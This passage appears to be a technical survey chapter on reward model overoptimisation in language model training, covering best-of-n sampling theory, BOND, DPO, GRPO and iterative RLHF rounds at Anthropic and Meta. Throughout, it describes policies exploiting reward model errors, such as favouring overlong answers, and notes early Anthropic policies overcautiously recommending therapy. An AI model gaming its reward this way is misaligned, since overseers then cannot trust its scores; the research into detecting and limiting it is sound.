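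Larger reward models did better. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and $\beta$ fell as the models grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size performed close to chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons did not. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

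Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same quality. Best-of-n stays close to the original policy, and its divergence grows only with log n. Reinforcement learning changes the policy step by step, and some of those changes are unrelated to the reward. Plotting the gold score against the proxy score made the two methods look much more alike. KL divergence is therefore a good measure of how much a single method has optimized, but a poor way to compare two methods.

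Gao and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between the scores, but only the second explains the fall. The first is random error. Suppose a score is true quality plus independent noise, and the two vary equally. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better. Under these assumptions, quality still rises with n, but the best of 64 answers gains about 1.66 standard deviations of quality instead of the 2.34 it would gain without noise.

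Quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse among the highest-scoring answers. This happens when the reward model has learned a rule that holds for typical answers but fails for unusual ones. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping, and best-of-n sampling then favors those overlong answers.

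The experiment uses a gold model in place of people, so it leaves out one source of error. People sometimes prefer an answer that only appears to be what they asked for, and the gap between a proxy and a gold model cannot measure this error.

### What later experiments confirmed and revised

The finding that quality rises and then falls has held up well, but the exact shape of the curves has held up less well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and measured quality by win rates judged by GPT-4. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form Gao and colleagues gave for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so these data don't establish which of the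 two curves is right. They do show that overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the constants depend on the amount of data, but Aouad and colleagues derive a rule for the peak. Their theory gives both the gain and the KL divergence at which to stop, which grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Since the divergence of best-of-n also grows with log n, a developer with ten times as many comparisons can use roughly ten times as many samples before reaching the stopping point, though the gain in quality is small. The predicted curve still fitted well when a third of the labels were flipped, with an $R^2$ between 0.95 and 0.96.

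Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, and found weak evidence for it. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that this does not hold across different kinds of judge. They trained language models to judge which of two short stories was better, with a 32-billion-parameter gold model as the reference. Some judges reasoned in writing before answering, and others answered at once. Each judge compared pairs of stories from a policy as it trained, and the policy learned from the verdicts by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

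Judges that reasoned first were more accurate at every size, but policies trained by non-reasoning judges reached higher peaks in seven of eight matched settings. With judge and policy both at 4 billion parameters, the reasoning judge's policy peaked at a gold rating of 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460, while the non-reasoning judge's policy peaked at 961. A reasoning judge with no special training was only 60% accurate, against 83% for the trained one, but its policy was rated higher at step 460, at 542. Reasoning may not explain the worse policies, because the reasoning and non-reasoning judges were also trained by different methods. Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy, which agrees with Gao and colleagues.

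Tests with objectively correct answers show the same dependence on the scorer. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) drew 8,192 answers per question from Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Selection with a reward model of 1.4 billion parameters lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while reward models of 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters raised it by 4.1%, 12.1% and 13.1%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says errors begin to dominate at about 64 to 256 samples. That is a reasonable warning, but the two largest reward models here were still useful far beyond that range. Label noise also matters. In an earlier experiment cited by Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, quality fell beyond 16 samples when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

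### The dispute over whether best-of-n is optimal

If too many samples do harm, a developer can look for the right number. Whether best-of-n with a well-chosen n is then the best available method depends on the assumptions. Huang, Block and colleagues proved that it is suboptimal. A year later, Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, proved under different assumptions that it is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

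Huang and colleagues measure the reward model's error by $\varepsilon^2$, the average squared difference between its score and the true reward over the policy's answers. The goal is a high average true reward. They compare each method with a target policy $\pi^\star$, and define the coverage of the original policy $\pi$ as

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^\star}\left[\frac{\pi^\star(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

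If the target gives only good answers, in their original proportions, and those had a probability of 1%, then $C$ is 100. A high value therefore means poor coverage. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants, best-of-n falls short of the target by at most

$$\frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

The first term shrinks as n grows because a good answer is more likely to be among the samples. The second term grows because selection can multiply the probability of an answer, and therefore the average squared error, by up to n. For example, a squared error of 0.0001 could mean that the reward model overrates 1% of answers by 0.1 and scores the rest exactly right. A single sample is overrated only 1% of the time, but a hundred samples include at least one overrated answer 63% of the time, and selection may well pick it because of its inflated score.

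The best choice of n balances the two terms and leaves a shortfall that grows as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. Huang and colleagues constructed problems in which best-of-n cannot do better for any n. They also showed that another method can reduce the shortfall to the order of $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which no method can improve on in general. The difference is substantial when the reward model is good. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the shortfall is around 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 for the other method, again ignoring coverage and constants.

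Sriraman and Block object to both the error measure and the goal. Doubling every score changes none of the picks that best-of-n makes, but it does change the squared error. And since developers train reward models on comparisons and usually evaluate chat models by comparisons, there may be no true numerical reward to average. They measure error as $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, the probability that the reward model and the true preference disagree about which of two of the policy's answers is better. The goal is a high win rate against the original policy. Best-of-n then falls short by at most about

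$$n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} \log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}) + \mathcal{E}_{n/\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})}(\pi^\star \,\|\, \pi), \qquad \mathcal{E}_M(\pi^\star \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\left(\frac{\pi^\star(y)}{\pi(y)} - M\right)_+\right]$$

The second part measures coverage. It adds up the probability that the target gives to answers in excess of $M$ times what the original policy gives them, since making up a difference of that size takes about $M$ samples. If good answers have a probability of 1% under the original policy, this part reaches zero once $M$ is 100. Sriraman and Block then proved that every method that works by sampling and scoring has a worst case of nearly the same size.

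The papers reach different conclusions mostly because of the goal each sets, average reward or win rate. In the earlier paper, best-of-n fails on problems with rare answers whose true reward is very different from their score. Such answers can greatly change the average reward but hardly affect the win rate, because a loss counts the same however bad the answer is. The error measure also has to match the goal. A small pairwise error cannot guarantee a high average reward, because it measures only how well answers are ordered, not how far apart they are. When answers are either right or wrong, the two goals coincide, and the papers agree that a well-chosen n is close to optimal.

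Win rate is a more natural goal than average true reward for ordinary chat, where comparisons are the only evidence of quality, but it is a poor goal where some mistakes are much worse than others. If a user asks how to remove wax from a tablecloth, an answer that recommends using petrol beside a hot iron and one that suggests buying a new tablecloth both count as a loss against a better answer. Only average true reward would penalize the dangerous answer more.

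Both theories describe the worst case, and real reward models are too inaccurate for the guarantees to be informative. If a reward model gets 20% of pairs wrong, the term $n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ reaches 1 at five samples, and the guarantee no longer rules out the largest possible loss. Yet selection often keeps helping at hundreds or thousands of samples, presumably because real errors are spread more widely than in the constructed problems. The theory is more useful for explaining why performance declines than for choosing n.

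### Ways to keep a large n from doing harm

Both papers find that best-of-n eventually does harm as n grows. They attribute this to n controlling both how many answers the method searches and how heavily it relies on the scores. Each paper proposes a remedy that sets the two separately.

Huang and colleagues call their method InferenceTimePessimism. It changes the probability of each answer to

$$\pi(y \mid x)\cdot \max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

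$\hat r$ is the reward model's score, $\beta$ sets the amount of caution, and $\lambda$ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers below the cutoff are never chosen, and above it the weight rises linearly with the score. Under a KL penalty, the weight would rise exponentially, which favours a few very high scores much more strongly. The method estimates $\lambda$ from a batch of samples, then checks samples one at a time, accepting each with a probability that depends on its weight. For a fixed $\beta$, the guarantee does not get worse as the number of samples grows.

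On the GSM8K questions, this turned the 5.6% loss with the smallest reward model into a gain of 0.9%. It made almost no difference with the two largest reward models. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Huang and colleagues tuned $\beta$ but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n.

Sriraman and Block propose a simpler method that draws $N$ answers, keeps the best $N/M$ by score, and returns one of these at random. With $N$ at 1,024 and $M$ at 64, it picks at random from the top 16. With $M$ fixed, drawing more answers makes the estimate of the top 1/64 more precise without making the selection more extreme. With a perfect scorer, a random pick from the top 1/64 beats a fresh answer 99.2% of the time, slightly more often than the best of 64 does, but at a KL divergence of 4.16 nats instead of 3.17. Their guarantee for the win rate matches that of a well-tuned best-of-n, and they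 proved that InferenceTimePessimism can do much worse on this measure. The developer still has to choose $M$, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where a large n is not a concern.

Regularised best-of-n, an older group of remedies, subtracts a penalty from each score before picking the highest. One version, from *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024), penalises an answer for its average distance from the other samples, computed from numerical representations of their meaning. An odd answer therefore needs a much higher score to win than one that resembles most of the others. Another version penalises answers to which the policy assigns low probability.

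Ichihara and colleagues explain why such penalties can work. They study a version that picks answers at random according to adjusted probabilities, and show that maximising the score minus a KL penalty is the same as maximising the worst-case score over a set of possible reward model errors. That set allows large errors only on answers that are improbable under the original policy, which are also those for which the reward model had the fewest training examples. The proof does not directly cover the original methods, which always pick the answer with the highest penalised score. In their experiments, a penalty based only on answer length did as well as the more complicated penalties or better.

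## Fine-tuning the model on the selected answers

Best-of-n sampling generates n answers every time someone uses the model. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, describe fine-tuning as doing this computation once, during training, instead of for every input. Suppose training takes 16 answers to each of 100,000 prompts, or 1.6 million answers. Best-of-16 generates 15 more answers per request than the fine-tuned model, so it uses more computation overall after about 107,000 requests, not counting the computation for the fine-tuning itself.

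The next round also starts from a better policy. If a policy gives good answers 1% of the time, best-of-4 with a perfect scorer returns one 3.9% of the time. A policy that has learned to match this gives a good answer 3.9% of the time with a single sample, and four samples from it include a good one 15% of the time.

The main methods differ in what they do with the losing answers, as the table shows for the four answers about candle wax. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a reinforcement-learning method from DeepSeek. Its numbers show how strongly it raises or lowers each answer's probability.

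| Answer | Score | Rejection sampling | DPO on best and worst | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrape and iron | 1.8 | imitates | raises | +1.4 |
| Same advice after a history of candles | 0.7 | discards | ignores | +0.4 |
| Rub with a wet cloth | −0.6 | discards | ignores | −0.7 |
| Buy a new tablecloth | −1.1 | discards | lowers | −1.1 |

### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

The simplest method is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the winners. Developers often reuse the prompts from the SFT stage and sample the answers at a temperature of about 0.7 to 1.0. With the selected answers in a dataset $D$, training maximises

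$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Lambert describes two ways to fill $D$. One takes the best answer to each prompt, and the other takes the highest-scoring answers across all prompts. In his example with five prompts and four answers each, the top five overall include two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Selecting across prompts is risky with a Bradley-Terry reward model because its scores are strictly comparable only within a prompt. Choosing within each prompt avoids this problem, but when all the answers to a prompt are poor, the policy trains on the least bad one.

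A developer with an automatic correctness check can keep every correct answer, but most of the training data then comes from easy prompts. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, sampled 192 answers to each of 100 counting problems. The 34 hardest problems supplied only 595 of the 7,961 answers that passed the filter.

Unselected answers have no direct effect on the policy. Their probability falls only because the selected answers become more probable. As a control, Lambert suggests training a second copy of the model on answers chosen at random from the same samples. If the copy trained on the answers the reward model selected does no better, selecting with the reward model has not helped.

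### Matching the whole best-of-n distribution

Supervised fine-tuning on best-of-n samples minimises the KL divergence from the best-of-n distribution $\pi_n$ to the policy $\pi$. This divergence is large when the policy gives little probability to an answer that selection often returns, so training spreads the policy out to cover all such answers. It penalises the policy much less for giving bad ones. The reverse divergence, from $\pi$ to $\pi_n$, is large when the policy gives answers that selection would almost never return, but minimising it alone can make the policy collapse onto a few answers.

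BOND, short for best-of-n distillation, minimises a weighted sum of the two. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, write the objective as

$$(1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n, \pi) + w\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_n)$$

They minimise the first term by imitating best-of-n samples. The second term is a reinforcement-learning problem in which the reward is $\log u$, where $u$ is again an answer's rank among the original policy's answers. An answer at the median gets a reward of −0.69 and one at the first percentile gets −4.6, while moving from the 90th percentile to the 99th adds less than 0.1. The reward therefore discourages bad answers much more than it encourages the very best ones. The reward also depends only on rank, so rescaling the reward model's scores doesn't change it. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that both properties make the reward model harder to exploit.

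Estimating $u$ takes extra samples, 16 per prompt in the first experiments. The practical version, J-BOND, uses three, one from the current policy and two from an "anchor", a slowly moving average of earlier versions of the policy. The policy is trained to imitate the better of the two anchor answers. Its own answer gets a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both of them and zero otherwise. A median answer scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −(log 16)/4, or log 0.5, which equals $\log u$ for that answer, but the estimate is crude for other answers.

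### What repetition does in the ideal case

J-BOND never selects from more than two answers at a time, yet it can reach the equivalent of a very large n, because selection compounds. For a given prompt, let $F(s)$ be the probability that a random answer scores at most $s$. The scores of the best of n are distributed as $F^n$, as with the ranks in the previous section, and so are those of a policy that learns the best-of-n distribution exactly. Repeating the process on this policy gives $(F^n)^n = F^{n^2}$, and after $k$ rounds the distribution is

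$$F^{\,n^k}$$

The developer draws $nk$ samples per prompt for this instead of $n^k$. Three rounds of best-of-4 match best-of-64 with 12 samples instead of 64.

The result assumes that every round uses the same reward model and that the policy reproduces each best-of-n distribution exactly. The second assumption is strong because the one selected answer per prompt is a single draw from the distribution, and the policy has to learn the rest from other prompts. The count of 12 also leaves out three training runs.

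In the table below, quality follows the best-of-n curve of Gao and colleagues with the constants from the earlier example, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Samples per prompt | Equivalent n | Share of answers from the original top 1% | KL from the start (nats) | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4% | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 15% | 1.84 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 12 | 64 | 47% | 3.17 | 0.83 |
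| 4 | 16 | 256 | 92% | 4.55 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 20 | 1,024 | over 99.9% | 5.93 | 0.66 |

The "top 1%" of answers are those the reward model scores highest, and they go from rare to usual in four rounds whether they are good or just overrated, as very long answers may be. Keeping n small in each round does not prevent this, and with these constants the fourth round already lowers quality. Each round moves the policy 0.64 nats from the previous version, but after three rounds it is 3.17 nats from the start, not the 1.9 that adding the distances would give. A developer who checks only the distance from the last version will underestimate how far the policy has moved from the answers that people compared. This is why projects retrain the reward model between rounds.

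Sessa and colleagues tested repetition on summaries of news articles. Without repetition, at a fixed n of 4, 8 or 16, the reward levelled off, sooner for smaller n. With n at 2 or 4 and an anchor that moved every 1,000 steps, the reward kept rising, and the gain for a given KL divergence was about the same as without repetition, as the derivation predicts. On Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, J-BOND reached a higher reward at the same KL divergence than REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, at all four penalty strengths they tried. Updating the anchor gradually instead of every 50 steps gave the same reward at a noticeably lower KL divergence. All these curves plot the score of the reward model that the policy was training against, so they show that BOND optimises efficiently but not where true quality peaked. Google used J-BOND for several released models, including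 Gemma 1.1.

### DPO on the best and worst answers

Direct preference optimisation learns from losing answers too, and in its original form it needs no reward model. The derivation begins with the best policy under a KL penalty, described earlier, with $\rho$ as the starting model:

$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\rho(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

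$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^\star(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Every policy thus implies a reward for every answer. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over all possible texts, but it is the same for two answers to the same prompt and disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss, with $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one:

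$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\rho(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\rho(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Each step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by the probability of the wrong order under the implied reward. Pairs the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a common setting, predicting the chosen answer with 73% confidence requires the ratio of the two probabilities to grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. For two answers of 200 tokens each, changing the probability of every token by about 2.5% is enough to produce this growth.

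In each iteration, the policy samples several answers to each prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked answers form the preference pair. This requires at least two samples, and sampling more makes the contrast between the paired answers clearer.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can improve even as the chosen answer becomes less likely. If the chosen answer falls from a probability of 0.20 to 0.10 while the rejected one falls from 0.20 to 0.01, the loss improves, although the good answer is half as likely and 0.29 of the probability has gone to answers that nobody judged. Lambert calls this preference displacement and reports that in practice both probabilities often fall. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) also finds that DPO fails to raise the probability of chosen answers enough, and mentions the common repair of adding the supervised loss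 on the chosen answer. Sampling from the current policy may make this repair unnecessary. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried the extra term in online training on mathematics and saw no benefit, because the chosen answers' probabilities had not fallen much without it. However, their DPO runs often diverged suddenly until they changed the optimiser's settings. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that DPO is sensitive to wrong labels and can exploit answer length.

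### Policy-gradient methods

Policy-gradient methods use every sampled answer. They follow the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[A(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

where the advantage $A$ measures how much better the answer is than expected. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The algorithms differ mostly in where the expectation comes from. PPO trains another network, the critic, to predict the score, so it can learn from a single answer per prompt. It then has to keep four models running together, namely the policy, the starting model, the reward model and the critic.

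GRPO drops the critic and compares each answer with the others in its group. The scores for the wax answers have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.13. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the values in the first table. GRPO slightly raises the probability of the padded answer because it scored above average, whereas rejection sampling would have discarded it. Lanchantin and colleagues found no further gain on mathematics from groups of more than eight answers.

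To get several updates from one batch of answers, PPO and GRPO limit how far each token's probability can move. With $s_t$ as the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, they maximise

$$\min\big(s_t A,\ \mathrm{clip}(s_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, a token in a good answer stops gaining from the batch once its probability has risen by 20%.

When every answer in a group gets the same reward, the advantages are all zero and GRPO learns nothing from the prompt. This happens often with automatic checks. In Chaudhry's runs on problems of mixed difficulty, the share of such groups rose from under 30% in the first 25 steps to more than 60% in the last 25. A learned reward model almost never gives exact ties, but if four answers score within 0.01 of one another, dividing by the standard deviation turns differences that may be pure noise into full-sized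 updates.

Another weakness is that the policy can drift from the starting model. In *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026), the KL divergence of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy rose from about 0.25 to 0.74 over 400 iterations of GRPO training against a reward model, with no penalty for drift. The paper calls this a textbook sign of overoptimisation, but it is better described as a warning, since a policy has to move to improve.

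### Head-to-head comparisons

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared the methods on mathematics, using an automatic check of the final answer instead of a reward model. For rejection sampling and GRPO, they drew four new answers to each of 1,024 prompts at every iteration. They tuned each method separately. The table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks, in per cent.

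| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| The same with clipping | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | not tested |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Rejection sampling with clipping came within a point of GRPO although it trained only on correct answers. It improved faster for about the first 100 iterations, but then its answers became much less varied, progress slowed and GRPO overtook it. Wrong answers seem to help mainly by keeping the policy's answers varied. But they can also do harm, and plain REINFORCE did worse than GRPO largely because it trained on prompts where every answer was wrong. GRPO skips these prompts automatically.

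Chaudhry found a much larger gap, with GRPO leading rejection-sampling fine-tuning by 8.4 to 10.9 points when both used the same prompts. The model, a 4-billion-parameter member of the Qwen family, started at 67.3% on held-out counting problems. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning left it between 65.9% and 69.6%, depending on the training prompts, even after 27 tuning runs. GRPO reached 74.3% to 78.8% with a borrowed recipe and no tuning. Most of GRPO's gain came from the hardest third of the problems, which data from easy prompts had crowded out of the rejection-sampling sets.

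The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Xiong and colleagues sampled from the current policy at every iteration and had about 860,000 problems, while Chaudhry sampled once, from the base model, on at most 100 problems. When he resampled from the updated policy for three rounds, rejection sampling recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. This result is suggestive at best, because re-evaluating a model on another machine changed its score by up to 2.3 points. The other 7.7 points could come from learning from failures or from GRPO's 300 sample refreshes, higher learning rate or larger number of samples, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

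Lanchantin and colleagues isolated the effect of refreshing by varying how many updates passed before the latest version of the policy supplied the answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and used a learned reward model for chat, so their study is the closest test of the loop described here. On AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark that corrects for length, with GPT-4 as judge, the starting model had a win rate of 27.3%. DPO on answers sampled once, before training, reached 53.2%. Refreshing every ten updates raised this to 81.6%, and refreshing at every update to 83.1%. GRPO reached 75.2%. On ArenaHard, with GPT-4o as judge, GRPO beat online DPO by 54.3 to 50.4, so the order of those two is unsettled. Fresh answers outperformed old ones on every benchmark, including mathematics, where refreshing every 100 updates was enough. Answers in the chat runs grew longer as the policy exploited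 the reward model's bias toward length, so the team chose the saved version with the best length-corrected score.

New samples do not require new human comparisons, because an existing reward model can score them. A project that collects comparisons only a few times can still sample from the current policy thousands of times between collections, though continued training against the same reward model increasingly favors answers that it mistakenly scores too high.

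Fresh samples help little when the policy almost never produces the right answer. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to follow a supplied document when it contradicts what they learned in training. GRPO improved the models little because its samples almost never included correct answers. Supervised fine-tuning improved them more, and DPO improved them most, because the data for both methods already contained correct answers.

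Model size may also change the ranking. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared algorithms in about 240 runs. At 1.5 billion parameters, a GRPO variant scored highest on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, with 58.0% against 49.1% for DPO. SimPO, a version of DPO that does not use the starting model as a reference, scored only 38.7%. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO was the best of the methods tested, with 85.8%, and supervised fine-tuning was the worst, with 76.4%, though Li did not run reinforcement learning at that size. Formatting explains much of this reversal. When the final answer is read more leniently, SimPO loses 4.9 points and supervised fine-tuning gains 3.9, which leaves them less than a point apart. Li's more dependable finding is that none of 19 modified versions of DPO significantly beat the original. Lambert also considers the choice of algorithm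 far less important than the starting model and the data.

### The case for and against a separate reward model

DPO is appealing because it can skip the reward model. *Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in DPO's original test, GPT-4 preferred its summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Most later comparisons favoured reinforcement learning, though only slightly, according to Lambert. He still recommends that most people start with DPO, because it takes little compute and lets them try out new data quickly.

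Swamy and colleagues proved that training with a reward model produces the same policy as training directly on preferences if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the optimum. Any real advantage of using a reward model must therefore come from a failure of those assumptions. They argue that the advantage arises because judging is simpler to learn than writing.

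The reward implied by a DPO-trained policy tends to be less accurate than a separate reward model trained on the same data. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found this consistently for models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, attribute the weakness to the implied reward's dependence on exact wording. The implied reward is a sum over the probabilities of specific tokens, so raising it for one answer may leave the reward for a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. A separate reward model scores the network's internal representation of the text, which is similar for an answer and its paraphrase. In their tests, implied rewards did worse than separate reward models on paraphrased or translated answers, but as well or better when the subject changed from chat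 to mathematics or code.

Razin and colleagues also dispute the claim that implied rewards rank answers poorly because the policy must also learn to write them. They trained a model to recognise a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start, which is easy to check but hard to find. Its implied reward ranked the valid route higher in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more often than a separate reward model did, yet the model could not write a single valid route. This counts against one version of the argument from simplicity. But it also shows that ranking answers almost perfectly is not enough for a policy to produce good ones without a way to search for them.

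The results from Lanchantin and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their online DPO used a separate reward model to label each new pair, and it performed about as well as GRPO. DPO on old answers, labelled by the same reward model, performed much worse. A separate reward model is useful mainly because it can score answers that did not exist when people made their comparisons, whichever loss then trains the policy.

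*Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented training recipe, uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO so that the reward acts on the policy's own answers. It uses an open reward model and no newly collected comparisons. Because a policy can easily exploit a learned reward, the recipe puts the reinforcement learning stage last, to limit how long the policy trains against the reward, and adds a length penalty.

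## Successive rounds with fresh human comparisons

A fixed reward model becomes outdated as the policy improves, because it has to rank answers that are better than most of those in its training data.

The old comparisons provide little information about how to choose between good answers, as a rough calculation shows. If people compare 44,000 pairs of answers from the starting policy, both answers will come from that policy's top 1% in only one pair in 10,000, or about four pairs. If best-of-16 sampling selects the answers instead, each has about a 15% chance of coming from the original top 1%, and both do in about 2% of pairs. A batch of 52,000 comparisons would then include over 1,100 such pairs.

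Some of the selected answers will be bad ones that the reward model overrates, and comparing these is useful too. For example, if the reward model overrates long answers and the policy has learned to write them, the next batch will be full of them. Whenever a judge prefers the shorter of two answers, the label contradicts the reward model's prediction, and training on it produces a large correction. The old comparisons included too few answers of that length to correct the error.

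The batch sizes in the calculation come from an Anthropic project. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested their reward models on pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, and found that accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. Part of the decline comes from a shortage of good answers in the training data, which fresh comparisons can fix. The rest occurs because two good answers are harder to tell apart.

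They also split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then optimised a policy against one model and scored the results with the other. The scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the independent one, which suggests that the policy was exploiting quirks of its set of comparisons. Larger reward models were more robust. The test may understate the problem, because two reward models trained on comparisons from the same crowdworkers can share mistakes.

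### Anthropic's weekly updates

Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with 52-billion-parameter models about any task that involved text. At each turn they picked the more helpful of two replies, and a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Anthropic vetted the workers on their writing, not on their choices, and its researchers agreed with those choices only about 63% of the time. The table shows where each of the three batches of comparisons came from. Its last column gives the accuracy of a reward model trained on all three batches, measured on held-out pairs from each.

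| Batch | Source of the answers | Comparisons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A model that behaves like the base model with example conversations in its prompt | 44,000 | 74% |
| Rejection sampling | The best of several answers, usually 16, from the same model | 52,000 | 70% |
| Online | Policies trained by reinforcement learning, updated about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | 67% |

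To collect the online batch, the team trained the best policy it could and had crowdworkers compare its answers. It then mixed the new comparisons with all the earlier ones, trained new reward models on the mixture and new policies against those, and repeated the process. Each new policy started from the original model rather than the previous week's policy, so only the comparisons carried over between rounds. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers less varied, which would also narrow the data, so the team showed crowdworkers answers from several versions of the policy at once.

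The reward model did worst on the online answers even though its training data included thousands of comparisons between such answers, so staleness can't explain the whole decline in accuracy. Much of the decline probably occurred because the answers in each pair were closer in quality, as with the growing share of near ties in Meta's data, although the online batch was also the smallest. Bai and colleagues found the decline encouraging because it suggested that the answers had improved.

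Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online policies to policies trained on the first two batches alone. The test was not quite fair, because the online policies were trained with about 20% more comparisons and better settings, including a reward model that could process twice as much text. Bai and colleagues therefore trained two policies with identical settings and about the same number of comparisons. One used a reward model trained on the 44,000 base comparisons, and the other used a reward model trained on about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three batches. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

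This is good evidence that comparisons of better answers are more useful than the same number of comparisons of worse ones, but weaker evidence that the weekly updates helped. A third of the mixture came from best-of-16 sampling, which does not require retraining the policy, and the test did not include a mixture without online data. The labels may also have improved, since the pool of crowdworkers changed during the project and Bai and colleagues expected that its quality had risen.

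The weekly updates did not end the staleness either. During training, the online policies' gains, as judged by crowdworkers, did not match the reward models' predictions. The team attributed a significant part of the mismatch to answers unlike those in the comparisons.

The test also covered only helpfulness. Anthropic collected another 44,000 comparisons from conversations in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies, but 42,000 of them came from the original model and none from the online policies. Workers also picked the more harmful reply at each turn, so the data rarely showed a thoughtful response to a harmful request. Policies trained earlier in the project reached harmlessness scores at the upper end of the range in the comparisons, and many of them recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Training with a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved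 the problem. Bai and colleagues concluded that future workers should pick the best reply rather than the more harmful one.

### Llama 2's five versions

Meta ran the loop on a much larger scale for Llama 2-Chat. It first collected 27,540 example answers for supervised fine-tuning. When the team checked 180 examples by hand, the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the annotators' own, so Meta had annotators concentrate on comparing answers instead. Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the policy's answers change. Annotators therefore compared answers from the latest versions before each new round of tuning. Meta trained five versions this way, V1 to V5, each starting from the base model.

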